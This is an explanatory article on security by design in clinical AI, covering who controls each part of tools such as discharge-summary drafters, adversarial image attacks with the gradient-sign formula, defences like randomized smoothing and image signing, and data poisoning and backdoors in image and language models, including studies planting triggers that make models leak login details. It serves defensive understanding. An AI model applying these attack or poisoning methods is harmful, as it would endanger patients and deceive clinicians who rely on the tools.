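# Security by design in clinical AI, and why physicians rarely see the weaknesses of their tools

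## The parts of a clinical AI system and who controls them

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence to read scans, draft notes, summarise records and answer clinical questions. Each tool contains a model, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which its developer has tuned on examples until the output was right often enough to be useful. To help a patient, the model also needs data, software that supplies the data, connections to the hospital's other systems and a screen where somebody reads the result. The model and these other parts make up a clinical AI system. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argue that evaluation now has to cover the whole system, because the accuracy of a single model is no longer enough to show whether a tool is reliable.

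Most American physicians already work with such systems. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February, 72% of 1,342 physicians said they had at least one AI use in their practice. Thirty percent used AI for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 17% used it for help with diagnosis. The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), reports 81%, but in the survey report that figure covers "awareness or use" and seems to include the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered.

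Someone can deliberately make a clinical AI system go wrong. Who controls each part of the system determines where that person could interfere and who could notice.

### A tool that drafts discharge summaries

When a patient leaves, the hospital sends the next doctor a discharge summary, which covers what was wrong, what the staff did, which medicines the patient should take and who follows up. Suppose a hospital has a tool that drafts these summaries. The patient is 71, came in with pneumonia and takes warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose the ward changed twice during her stay. The physician presses a button in the electronic record, a draft appears, and he corrects and signs it. The hospital bought the tool from the company that sells its record system, the vendor. The vendor built the tool on a model trained by another company, the model developer.

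The university hospital in Groningen has a very similar tool. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) tested an Epic Systems product that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Epic is a large American maker of record systems.

A clinical AI system starts with training data. GPT-4o is a language model, which takes in text and predicts, one fragment at a time, what text is likely to follow. The developer trains it on a vast body of writing that a hospital cannot inspect. Mehri and colleagues could report only the date on which this data ended, October 2023. If a vendor trains the model further on medical text, the vendor controls that addition.

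Epic chose and maintains the version of the model used at the Groningen hospital. The hospital's researchers could not adjust the model or replace it with another. It ran through a Microsoft cloud service, so a third company was also involved.

The record entries are the next part of the system. Epic's tool received demographic details, the problem list, coded events and certain types of note, in chronological order. Laboratory values, vital signs and imaging findings were included only if someone had mentioned them in a note, so a clotting test for the patient on warfarin reaches the tool only if a colleague wrote about it. The vendor decides which kinds of entry the tool receives, but the contents come from everyone who writes in the record, and indirectly from the patient, whose account the staff write down.

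Other tools use retrieval, which means fetching documents or record entries for each request and adding them to what a language model reads before it answers. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Imperial College Healthcare in London put each patient's notes into a search index and fetched them by patient number, after leaving out some nursing notes and ward-meeting entries that the physicians found less useful. Duke University's health system built its own tool, Scout, which searches in several steps through notes, laboratory results, medications and imaging reports, and can include records from other institutions. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a rare fault in Scout's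 search, in which one component could fail halfway and, in principle, leave the model to write an answer without any evidence. The imaginary hospital's tool reads a fixed set of notes plus any letters from other hospitals that its search finds.

Software then joins the instructions and the patient's notes into the prompt, the single complete text that goes into the model. In Groningen the instructions belong to Epic, which keeps the wording secret, so the researchers could publish only a general description. Hospitals have sometimes had more control. When Epic let customers try an early version in December 2023, a team at NYU Langone in New York spent six weeks writing and testing its own instructions, as Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*. But the team had not designed the earlier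 steps, in which one model condensed every note of more than 500 characters and another merged the results into daily summaries and lists of changes between days. The merged summaries frequently put events in the wrong order. At Imperial, the default content filter on the GPT-4 service unexpectedly blocked prompts whose language it classed as violent, and the hospital had to set up its own configuration before the tool would process those notes.

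A tool's connections determine what it can reach and change. The vendor builds them, the hospital grants the permissions, and the hospital's IT security staff can test them. Duke tested Scout's connections between January and April 2026. Testers tried to pull data from one patient's record into another's and failed. They also found that an early version relied entirely on the record system to control who could see which patient's data, and that an unusual character substitution made Scout reveal more of its hidden instructions than its builders intended. Some tools may also write to the record. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical discharge assistant that prepares medication changes but waits for a clinician's approval before it updates the medication list or places a referral.

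Of all these parts, the physician sees only an editable draft. In routine use at Groningen, clinicians must review and edit it. How many errors they catch depends on whether they go back to the record and for how long. The Groningen reviewers noted no invented content in 292 AI-drafted summaries, but they read them without the full record, so they could judge whether a statement was plausible better than whether it was true. At NYU, residents had ten minutes with the record and three minutes to edit each text. Senior physicians who had also seen the record then compared the edited versions. They found the physician-written text freer of invented content in 26% of 200 comparisons and the AI-drafted text freer of it in 9.5%. Most of the differences were slight, and the models were older. Epic has since added citations that let readers open the note behind a statement.

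Finally, a vendor can update the model, the instructions or the selection of notes while the button in the record looks the same. The Groningen ratings therefore apply only to the configuration of April 2025. Duke logs each use of a saved Scout task with its response, so staff can re-evaluate the task after a model change. Before every release, Duke also runs two automatic tests to check that Scout cannot answer without evidence. A hospital that buys its tool can run similar tests from outside if it learns of the change.

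The table sets out the usual division for a bought tool, with an image-reading model in the last column.

| Part | Who controls it | Who can inspect it | Counterpart in an image-reading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Model developer; vendor for any training it adds | Whoever did the training | Scans with expert labels, often from several hospitals |
| Model | Model developer trains it; vendor picks the version | Model developer; others can only test its output | A smaller model for one task, which the vendor often trains itself |
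| Record entries and retrieved documents | Vendor sets the selection; staff, other hospitals and patients supply the contents | Hospital and physician | The scan, from the scanner or the image archive |
| Software that assembles the prompt | Vendor; sometimes the hospital in part | Vendor; hospital only for what it wrote | No prompt; software that crops and rescales the image |
| Connections to other systems | Vendor builds them; hospital grants access | Hospital IT security | Scanner, image archive, reading list |
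| Physician's screen | Vendor designs it; physician edits and signs | Physician | A mark, score or label next to the image |
| Updates | Vendor and model developer | Vendor; hospital by testing again | New version from the vendor, or retraining on new scans |

### What differs in an image-reading model

A model that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays follows an older pattern, which Baydili and colleagues describe as one model for one clinical objective, whereas a language model has general abilities that a vendor steers with instructions. The X-ray model can't take instructions, so an attacker has to change the pixels it receives or the scans it learns from. The discharge tool has more openings, because every note and letter it reads could also steer it.

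The two products also differ in how easily a physician can check their output. A radiologist can read the same image independently. A physician checking a discharge draft would have to go through perhaps a week of notes, which is the work the tool was meant to save. The two products may also fall under different rules. Mehri and colleagues state that their tool is not a medical device under European regulations because it only supports documentation. Each jurisdiction sets its own definition of a medical device.

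### Responsible for the decision, without a view of the parts

In both cases the physician decides and signs. Of the seven parts in the table, he can examine only the record and the screen. He cannot see the training data, the model's inner workings or the vendor's instructions, and he may not know when the system is updated. In the AMA's survey, 85% of physicians wanted to be either consulted about or responsible for adopting AI in their practice. Respondents ranked clear liability rules first among possible regulations that would raise their trust.

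The secure-by-design approach addresses this imbalance. It means that the maker builds in protection from the first design decision onward and is responsible for the result, so the customer does not have to add protection later or make up for its absence by being careful.

The hospital keeps some duties under any such arrangement. Goh and colleagues propose that the model's developer or vendor document where the training data came from, that the hospital's IT security team verify that account and the model's origin, and that a clinical governance committee oversee the tests of clinical performance. The individual physician's role comes mostly at the end, when they approve or reject an action with large consequences.

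### Errors, attacks and attackers

Clinical AI systems make many mistakes even when no one tampers with them. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of generative AI in hospital workflows, cites a pilot study of 356 AI-drafted visit notes, of which 18% had omissions and 11.5% had invented statements. At Duke, clinicians testing a discharge-summary task in April 2026 found that the model sometimes misread doses described in prose and added them up wrongly. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the error. They caught it before the task went into clinical use, and Duke now has Scout copy medication information word for word.

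An attack can put the same wrong warfarin dose on the screen as an ordinary error, but somebody has chosen it deliberately. Ordinary errors occur where the model is weak, so a test on a few hundred typical cases gives a fair idea of how often they occur. An attacker chooses the patient, the drug or the moment, and may make sure that everything else works normally. Goh and colleagues warn that standard tests can fail to distinguish a tampered model from a sound one. Robustness is how well a model keeps giving correct output when its input changes, whether by accident or by intent. A model can be robust to accidental changes, such as a new scanner or a typing error, and still fail when somebody designs a change to defeat it.

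An attacker is anyone who deliberately tries to make the system misbehave or leak data. What they need for an attack depends on which parts of the system they can already access.

An outsider without an account has to steal a login or get text or images into something the tool will read. Goh and colleagues point to imported notes and external documents, which for the discharge tool would include a letter from another hospital. Money is the obvious motive. A researcher at University College Dublin, quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note*, attributes the frequency of attacks on health care to valuable data and to security that lags well behind that of banks.

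A patient can put false information into a model's training data with only an appointment, because what she tells the staff enters the record. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi (2026) imagines a campaign in which 200 to 500 recruits visit clinics over 12 to 18 months with scripted symptoms, so that models later trained on those records learn a false pattern. An insurer might do this to cut payouts, or a drug company to steer prescriptions. Abtahi gives the scenario a low confidence rating and knows of no precedent.

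Abtahi is more worried about insiders. Radiology technicians, laboratory staff, data analysts and research coordinators can add or alter data as part of their jobs, without touching the model or its code. In one scenario, someone with access to the image archive puts 250 to 300 doctored images among the million used to retrain a pneumonia model. Such a person might want to harm a particular group of patients, damage the institution or gain personally.

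An attacker with a supplier's access can reach deepest into the system and affect the most institutions. The attacker could be an employee of the vendor or the model developer, or a state that has broken into either company. Abtahi estimates that one corrupted medical model could affect 50 to 200 institutions at once. None of these institutions would have done anything wrong, and few could inspect the model to detect the corruption.

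Nearly all the measured evidence for such attacks comes from laboratory tests. In the 41 security studies Abtahi collected, attackers typically succeeded in 60% or more of attempts, but all of these rates come from controlled experiments. Many of the image experiments used public collections of everyday photographs, and only some used medical scans. Abtahi based the hospital scenarios on these results and labels the scenarios "not documented incidents". The attacks for which Goh and colleagues give results are also demonstrations by researchers. Ransomware attacks on hospitals do happen, but locked or stolen files are not evidence that anyone has manipulated a model. It is hard to say how often manipulation happens in practice, because a poisoned model's failures could look like bias or a change in the patient population. Abtahi estimates, from judgement rather than measurement, that detection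 would commonly take 6 to 12 months. An absence of reports could equally mean that attacks are rare or that hospitals have recorded them as ordinary errors.

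## Altered images and signals that change a model's reading

An attacker can change what a pneumonia model reports for a patient by altering that patient's X-ray, sometimes too faintly for a radiologist to see. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Researchers have made adversarial examples for X-rays, skin photographs, tissue slides, ultrasound and heart tracings.

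### How many tiny changes add up

A simple image model multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a fixed weight, adds up the results to get a score, and reports pneumonia if the score is above zero. Suppose the image has 50,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the weights have an average size of 0.001, some positive and some negative. An attacker who knows the weights brightens each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens each pixel with a negative weight by the same amount, which is between two and three of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary digital image. Both changes raise the score, by an average of 0.00001 per pixel, so across all 50,000 pixels it rises by 0.5. A scan that scored −0.2 now scores +0.3, and the model reports pneumonia.

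If noise of the same strength brightens or darkens each pixel at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by only about 0.002.

Real models have many layers, so no pixel has one fixed weight. The attacker uses the gradient instead, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the model's error would grow if that pixel became slightly brighter. Developers already compute gradients to train models, and the same software can compute them for the pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-line recipe:

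x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x is the original image and x′ the altered one. L is the loss, a number that measures how far the model's answer is from the right one, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel, +1 or −1, and ε is the size of the change. For the simple weighted sum, the formula produces the attack described above. The score moves by ε times the average size of the weights times the number of pixels, so the same ε can move the score further in a larger image. Stronger attacks take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each one and keep the total change to any pixel within ε.

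Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like weighted sums. This explanation shows why tiny changes can add up, but it is probably incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how networks behave along the path from an image to its altered version and found that the path crossed many separate linear pieces, rather than the single piece assumed in that explanation.

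### The first medical tests

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, built three models patterned on the best published at the time. One detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, another a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and the third melanoma in skin photographs. The researchers attacked each model with an invisible change to every pixel and, separately, with a visible patch over part of the image. They computed some attacks using the target model itself and others using a separately trained model of the same design. The table gives the share of images that each model classified correctly.

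| Images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible change, computed on the target model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible change, computed on the second model | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Visible patch, computed on the second model | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch made from an ordinary image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The attacks pushed every image towards the wrong answer, so accuracy could fall below chance. The last row is a control, which shows that covering part of the image reduced accuracy somewhat, but far less than a patch the researchers had computed to mislead the model.

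A year later, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) described the problem in *Science*, in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*. They wrote that nobody had yet found such an attack in health care, but that attacks could plausibly start with insurance fraud. Their evidence came from three research models with one common design, and the field has since moved on to much larger models.

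### What an attacker needs to know about a current model

An attacker with full access to a model's internals can change its reading with very small alterations to an image. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, cites results in which a change of 0.004, about one grey level, cut accuracy to 25.6% on CT scans, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI. Few outsiders have that access to a commercial product, but many vendors build on models that anyone can download, and an attacker can practise on those.

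Pathology offers the clearest recent test of this route. Several groups have released foundation models, trained on huge collections of tissue images, for others to build diagnostic tools on. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, computed one fixed noise pattern on the model UNI2-h, using 900 small tissue images and about 13 minutes on a single workstation. They added this pattern to new images from patients with bowel cancer, which the models had to sort into nine tissue types. With UNI2-h, accuracy fell to 12.27%, little better than a blind guess. The pattern also reduced accuracy with models that weren't used to compute it, for example from 97.23% to 25.52% with Virchow2 and from 96.42% to 48.69% with Prov-GigaPath. Random noise kept within the same strength limit as the pattern had a negligible effect on all seven models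 in the study.

These numbers need some qualification. The pattern could change a pixel by up to 20 of 255 grey levels, far more than in the cancer-imaging results above, although Wang and colleagues describe the altered images as almost indistinguishable from the originals. On a separate collection covering six tumour types, the drop was only about 20%. The pattern also disrupts the model's output without steering it to a chosen diagnosis, so it would suit sabotage better than fraud. Tailoring a separate pattern to each image cut accuracy on those images from 97.37% to zero, but such an attack requires a digital copy of the patient's tissue image. Wang and colleagues also tested small squares of tissue, whereas many clinical tools combine evidence from a whole slide. They expect the damage to extend to whole-slide tools but haven't shown it.

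Larger transfer figures exist, but they are easy to misread. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tested 3,500 combinations of models, attacks and medical image collections. On average, attacks computed on one model succeeded against another of the same family in 52.8% to 100% of cases, depending on the family and the collection. But the models had been trained on everyday photographs and not further trained on the medical tasks. The researchers counted any wrong answer after the image was altered as a success, and a model that has not learned a task gives many wrong answers even without an attack.

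Some attackers can only submit images to a model and see its output. In *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, Dietrich and McShannon (2026) simulated such attacks on a model that outlines thyroid nodules. They allowed 500 attempts per ultrasound clip and scored each outline by its overlap with the radiologist's, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). A general-purpose method that altered single pixels lowered the average score by 0.01. A method designed for ultrasound, which changed the natural graininess near the edge of the nodule, lowered it from 0.76 to 0.47 across 31 clips. The drop on individual clips ranged from 0.04 to 0.78.

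So access to the answers helped little without some knowledge of how ultrasound images look. Even the stronger result is a worst case, as Dietrich and McShannon acknowledge, because their search used the radiologist's outline to judge which attempts were working, and a real attacker usually wouldn't have that outline.

In *SCAR*, Jia and Liao (2025) report that adding a single pattern to heart tracings did not work as an attack across patients, because the shape of the heartbeat varies too much from person to person. The pattern measured up to 10 microvolts, a tenth of a millimetre on standard ECG paper. Their own attack uses smoother changes that imitate features of a real tracing. A cardiologist could in principle see these changes, but might take them for part of the patient's heartbeat.

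### Accidental change is a separate problem

A new scanner, a different exposure or a restless patient also changes the pixels. Baydili and colleagues note that a model's performance may drop at new institutions and on new data. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) tested the effect of such changes by applying 40 types of alteration across eight kinds of medical imaging. When models answered questions about an image, the medical models' performance fell by less than 20%, while the performance of Gemini-2.5-flash, a general Google model since replaced by newer versions, fell by 54%. For models that outline structures, nine of the 15 most damaging alterations were specific to medical imaging, so a standard test with blurred or darkened photographs would have missed them.

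The pathology models that failed on the computed pattern were almost unaffected by random noise of the same strength, so a vendor that tests only with noise could honestly report a good result. Attack tests don't show how well a model will work on images from a newer scanner.

Some attacks imitate natural variation. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) argues that changing individual pixels may not produce variation that a radiographer would find plausible. It instead uses an image generator to make altered X-rays, searching for text-like settings that lead the target model to a wrong answer. A check for odd-looking noise will be less useful if altered images look like the normal output of a busy department. That check has some promise against ordinary attacks. According to *LatAtk*, earlier work found that smaller changes make a model fail on medical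 images than on everyday photographs, but that software can easily detect the altered medical images because the changes extend well beyond the diseased area.

### Who could alter an image, and why not the report

Someone who can rewrite files in a hospital's image archive usually has simpler ways to do harm, such as changing the radiologist's report, deleting the scan or attaching it to another patient. A pixel attack would have to alter the image before the model processed it, and a radiologist who opened the image afterwards would still see the pneumonia. The intruder might instead forge a scan that misleads the radiologist as well, a danger that *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* examined. But an invisible change makes sense for such an intruder mainly where no person reads the image or the reader defers to the model. Some tools do work without a second reader.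 In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the first image-reading system that gives a diagnosis without a clinician's input.

The attack is more plausible when one party supplies the image and another runs the model. In the *Science* article, Finlayson and colleagues imagine an insurer that pays for the removal of a mole only after its own model has classified a photograph of it as melanoma. The dermatologist takes the photograph, but the insurer produces the result, so he can influence only the image.

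Even he would probably start with a cruder method, such as submitting a photograph of another patient's melanoma. The insurer could catch this by comparing the photograph with earlier ones, since skin, retinas and X-rays are often as individual as fingerprints. An invisible pixel change would pass the comparison because it preserves the patient's identifying features. If he used it only on borderline moles, on which experts disagree anyway, a human reviewer would have little basis for accusing him. A drug company could have a similar motive if a regulator accepted a model's tumour measurements as evidence that a treatment worked. An insurer could also do the reverse, altering mildly positive eye images to avoid paying for surgery.

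Some of these frauds could be committed without touching a file. An ophthalmologist could stick a computed patch on the camera lens. Finlayson and colleagues also cite experiments in which rotating an image to a particular angle was enough to change a model's answer. A dermatologist may hold the camera at any angle, so this kind of fraud would be hard to prove.

Dietrich and McShannon suggest that an attacker could also use a cloud service that accepts uploaded images, since any account holder, even one with few privileges, could submit variations and study the outputs. This would help in developing an attack, but the attacker would still need a way to get the altered image into a real patient's care. The fraud cases are more convincing than the sabotage cases, and they depend on how many payment and approval decisions are based on a model's reading alone.

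### Training on attacked images

The best-known defence is adversarial training. For each training image, the developer computes an attacked version, gives it the correct label and trains the model on both, computing new attacks as the model changes. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits and cut the error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise instead left it at 86% or higher. When the adversarially trained model still misread an attacked image, its average confidence in the wrong answer was 81.4%, so a confidence score would have given the user little warning.

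On those digits, accuracy on ordinary images even improved a little. Medical results are less consistent. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* concludes that the method rarely restores a model's original performance under attack and often lowers overall accuracy. But in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), a model that assesses CT image quality by finding faint objects became much more robust and kept its performance on that task. The method therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy, though this result on a narrow task may not carry over to diagnosis.

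Even a small loss of accuracy matters because it affects patients every day, whether or not anyone attacks the model. If a hospital uses a model to read 50,000 scans a year, a drop of one percentage point in accuracy means 500 more wrong readings. A hospital where a radiologist also reads every scan may reasonably refuse to accept lower accuracy in return for protection against attacks, while an insurer that uses a model alone to decide claims may accept it.

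Adversarial training also takes far more computing, since every training step includes an attack. In *CPR*, Jia and Liao (2025) call this burden prohibitive for ECG models. Nor does adversarial training guarantee robustness. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that a successful test shows only that one particular attack failed. It adds that stronger attacks later broke many defences of this general kind.

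Cleaning an image before the model processes it takes less work than retraining the model. Dietrich and McShannon blurred and filtered the attacked ultrasound images, which raised the average overlap from 0.47 to 0.57, well below the 0.76 measured before the attack. They did not test attacks adapted to the filter, so the true benefit may be smaller. On unaltered images the average overlap stayed at 0.76, but the model now included more of the nodule and also more of the healthy tissue around it.

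### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing does offer a guarantee. The software makes many copies of a scan, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most frequent answer. The added noise is much stronger than the attacker's change and drowns it out. Cohen and colleagues proved how large a change the result can withstand:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

σ is the strength of the noise. The model gives its most frequent answer on a share pA of the noisy copies and the runner-up on a share pB. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. No change smaller than R can alter the smoothed answer, where the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel.

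With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is about 0.32. If an attacker spreads a change of that size evenly over an image of 224 × 224 pixels, each pixel moves by 0.0014, roughly a third of one grey level. The change of 0.01 per pixel in the weighted-sum example has a total size of 2.24, seven times the guaranteed limit. Such an attack might still fail, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will. The guarantee also covers only the stability of the answer, so if the model misses a tumour on the original scan, smoothing can certify that wrong answer as stable.

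More noise raises the limit but also hides more of the picture. Cohen and colleagues measured this on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed model classified 67% of unaltered images correctly, and 49% correctly with a guarantee up to R = 0.5. With σ = 1.0, it classified only 44% correctly, and 12% correctly with a guarantee up to R = 3.0. Medical images may lose more, because noise could hide a hairline fracture even at a level that leaves a dog recognisable. Cohen and colleagues note that larger images tolerate more noise, so the method may work better on full-resolution scans than on scans the software has shrunk.

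Smoothing also takes time because it runs the model many times, and Jia and Liao consider it impractical for real-time heart monitoring. The delay would matter less for an X-ray that is waiting to be read.

### Signing the image

Adversarial training and smoothing are defenses for when altered images reach the model. Finlayson and colleagues proposed in *Science* that hospitals also make alterations detectable. When the scanner captures an image, software computes a hash, a short code that changes if even one pixel changes, and stores it securely. Before the model runs, or during a later investigation, anyone with access can recompute the hash and compare it with the stored one. An intruder who can change an image might also replace a hash stored next to it, but if the scanner adds a digital signature to the hash using a secret key, the intruder can't forge a valid replacement without that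 key.

Signing doesn't lower the model's accuracy, and it exposes any change made after capture, however small. If the signature also covers the patient's identity, it exposes a swapped scan as well. In the insurance example, a camera that signs its photographs would stop the dermatologist from editing them undetected. He could still choose a misleading angle or put a patch on the lens, and the camera would sign the resulting picture.

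The difficulty is mostly practical. The scanner, the archive and the AI tool all have to support the same check. Legitimate processing also breaks the signature, so the tool has to verify the original file before it crops or rescales the image. Hospitals replace shared systems slowly. Finlayson and colleagues noted in 2018 that most American hospitals were still using a 1978 edition of the international disease codes in 2013, although its successor had appeared in 1990. Images from outside the hospital may arrive unsigned for years. The model's own robustness remains the main technical protection for those images and against tricks with the lens or the angle. A hospital that buys its equipment cannot add signatures or robustness by itself, because the scanner's maker has to build in the key and the AI vendor has to retrain the model and verify the signature.

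## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

A scanner's signature protects an image from later tampering, but it doesn't help if someone has already corrupted the model that reads the image. Data poisoning means planting false or altered records in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. If the misbehaviour appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a mark on an image or a phrase in a note, researchers call this a backdoor.

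### From a contributed scan to a missed pneumonia

Suppose a technician works at a hospital that supplies chest X-rays to a vendor. The technician picks 250 scans that show pneumonia, draws a small white square in the black corner of each, and changes the label to "no pneumonia". The vendor pools them with scans from other hospitals into a set of one million. Automatic checks for damaged files and missing labels don't detect the changes.

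In the simple model that adds up weighted pixels, suppose the cloudy lung in a poisoned scan contributes +2 to the score, but the false label requires a score below zero. Training can't lower the weights on the lung pixels much, because thousands of correctly labelled pneumonias push them back up. The corner pixels that form the square are black in nearly every other scan, so those scans don't push their weights back up. The weights can fall until the square contributes −3 and the total drops to −1. In a scan without the square, the corner pixels have a brightness of 0, so the score doesn't change. A real network can likewise learn an extra rule for the square without losing its ability to recognize pneumonia.

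The vendor then tests the model on scans it kept out of training. If none of them contains the square, the test can't reveal the backdoor. If the vendor drew a tenth of the pool at random as its test set, about 25 of the poisoned scans would be in it, but because their labels are also false, the test would count the model's wrong answers on them as correct.

Once the model is in use, the attacker still needs the trigger to appear. Someone could add the square to a particular patient's scan, which requires access to the image. If the attacker instead chose a trigger that already appears in scans, such as the style of left-right marker that one hospital's radiographers use, the attack needs no further tampering.

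### General decline, harm to one group, and backdoors

Changing training labels at random makes a model worse for everybody, and an ordinary accuracy test will show it. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared this attack with backdoors on small images of handwritten digits and clothing. Changed labels visibly lowered accuracy. With backdoors, accuracy on clean digits changed by at most 1.15 percentage points and the largest loss on clothing was 3.3 points, yet at least 96.7% of triggered attacks succeeded. These tests poisoned up to 20% of the training data, far more than 250 scans in a million.

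Harm to one patient group is harder to detect than a general decline, though a test can still find it. For example, a test set might have 5,000 patients, of whom 200 belong to the group and 20 of those have pneumonia. If a sound model detects 18 of the 20 cases and a poisoned one detects 8, overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points, while the detection rate within the group falls from 90% to 40%. A vendor will notice this if it reports results for the group separately, but probably not if it reports only the overall result or if its test set includes only three patients from the group.

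Breaking results down by group doesn't expose a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the test set. The tester would have to guess the trigger or find it by other means.

### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Abtahi claims that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough to compromise a health care model, regardless of dataset size. The claim is based mainly on five studies. Two, from 2018 and 2019, covered attacks on image models. Wan and colleagues (2023) poisoned the examples used to train language models to follow instructions, and Rando and Tramèr (2023) poisoned the human ratings that developers use to adjust such models. The fifth, from October 2025, tested the effect of dataset size most directly.

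The list gives weaker support for hospital models than the claim suggests. Abtahi's summary table gives 200 to 400 samples for vision transformers and cites the 2018 study, but this type of image model dates from 2020. For language models that several hospitals train together, the table cites the instruction study by Wan and colleagues.

Abtahi's best-known example is a radiology model that misses early lung cancers in certain demographic groups because an insider slipped about 250 poisoned images into a dataset of a million. The case is hypothetical, and it is harder to bring about than a backdoor triggered by a white square, because the dataset would also contain correctly labeled cancers from the same groups. If there were 5,000 of them, 250 false labels would amount to an error rate of about 5%, and the model might learn very little from them. The number of poisoned images needed would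 probably depend on how many correct examples contradict them.

The October 2025 study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion adjustable values each. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained a little ordinary text, a trigger and several hundred random word fragments. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

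The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The researchers had expected that more clean text might dilute the poison, but larger models also learn from fewer examples, and the two effects seem to roughly cancel out.

They found the same pattern in two other tests. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, they used fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a particular purpose, to teach models to answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. In that test, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, even when the number of clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000.

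None of these behaviours resembles recommending a wrong warfarin dose for a certain kind of patient. Souly and colleagues say more complex behaviours may need more data. They did not test whether their backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw model into a product.

Two studies from autumn 2026 took up those questions. In *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), a company team ran 161 fine-tunings of a model with 4 billion adjustable values. The poisoned examples trained the model to add a command that sent out the user's login details once the system date reached 2026. Again the number of poisoned examples decided the outcome, but more were needed. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a command in the original training text, then trained the models further on clean data. The backdoor survived, and the models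 scored practically the same on standard tests as an unpoisoned model.

| Study | Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples and result |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 100 failed; 250 worked at all sizes |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | An extra command after a set date | None took hold below 750; most did from about 1,000 |
| Hu and colleagues | An attacker's command after a rare string | 2,500 worked on 1.4% of prompts; about 500,000 on 20% |

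The last row comes from single training runs, and a prompt counted as a success if the model gave the command at least once in 32 tries. The newer work therefore supports the view that a large clean dataset is poor protection, but it doesn't support 250 as a general figure. When Hu and colleagues used ordinary file paths containing a company's name as the trigger, the largest dose worked on about 93% of prompts. Such paths are the text equivalent of the left-right marker because they appear without an attacker inserting them.

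### False medicine in training text

Poisoned text can do harm without a trigger, as Alber, Yang and colleagues showed in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They simulated an attack by planting false medical information in a popular collection of training text, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. NYU Langone, where the team works, identifies the collection as the Pile and says an attacker could get such text into it by hiding a fake article in a web page's invisible code just before programs gather the page for training. One of the team's fakes was a study on the safety of opening the skull without anaesthesia.

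*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that when misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, harmful answers to prompts designed to elicit them rose by 4.8%. Scores on standard language tests did not change, probably because such tests contain few questions on the poisoned topics. An attacker who achieves a 4.8% rise is far from controlling what the model tells a physician, but the rise would affect every hospital that uses the model, and the attacker needs no access to any of them.

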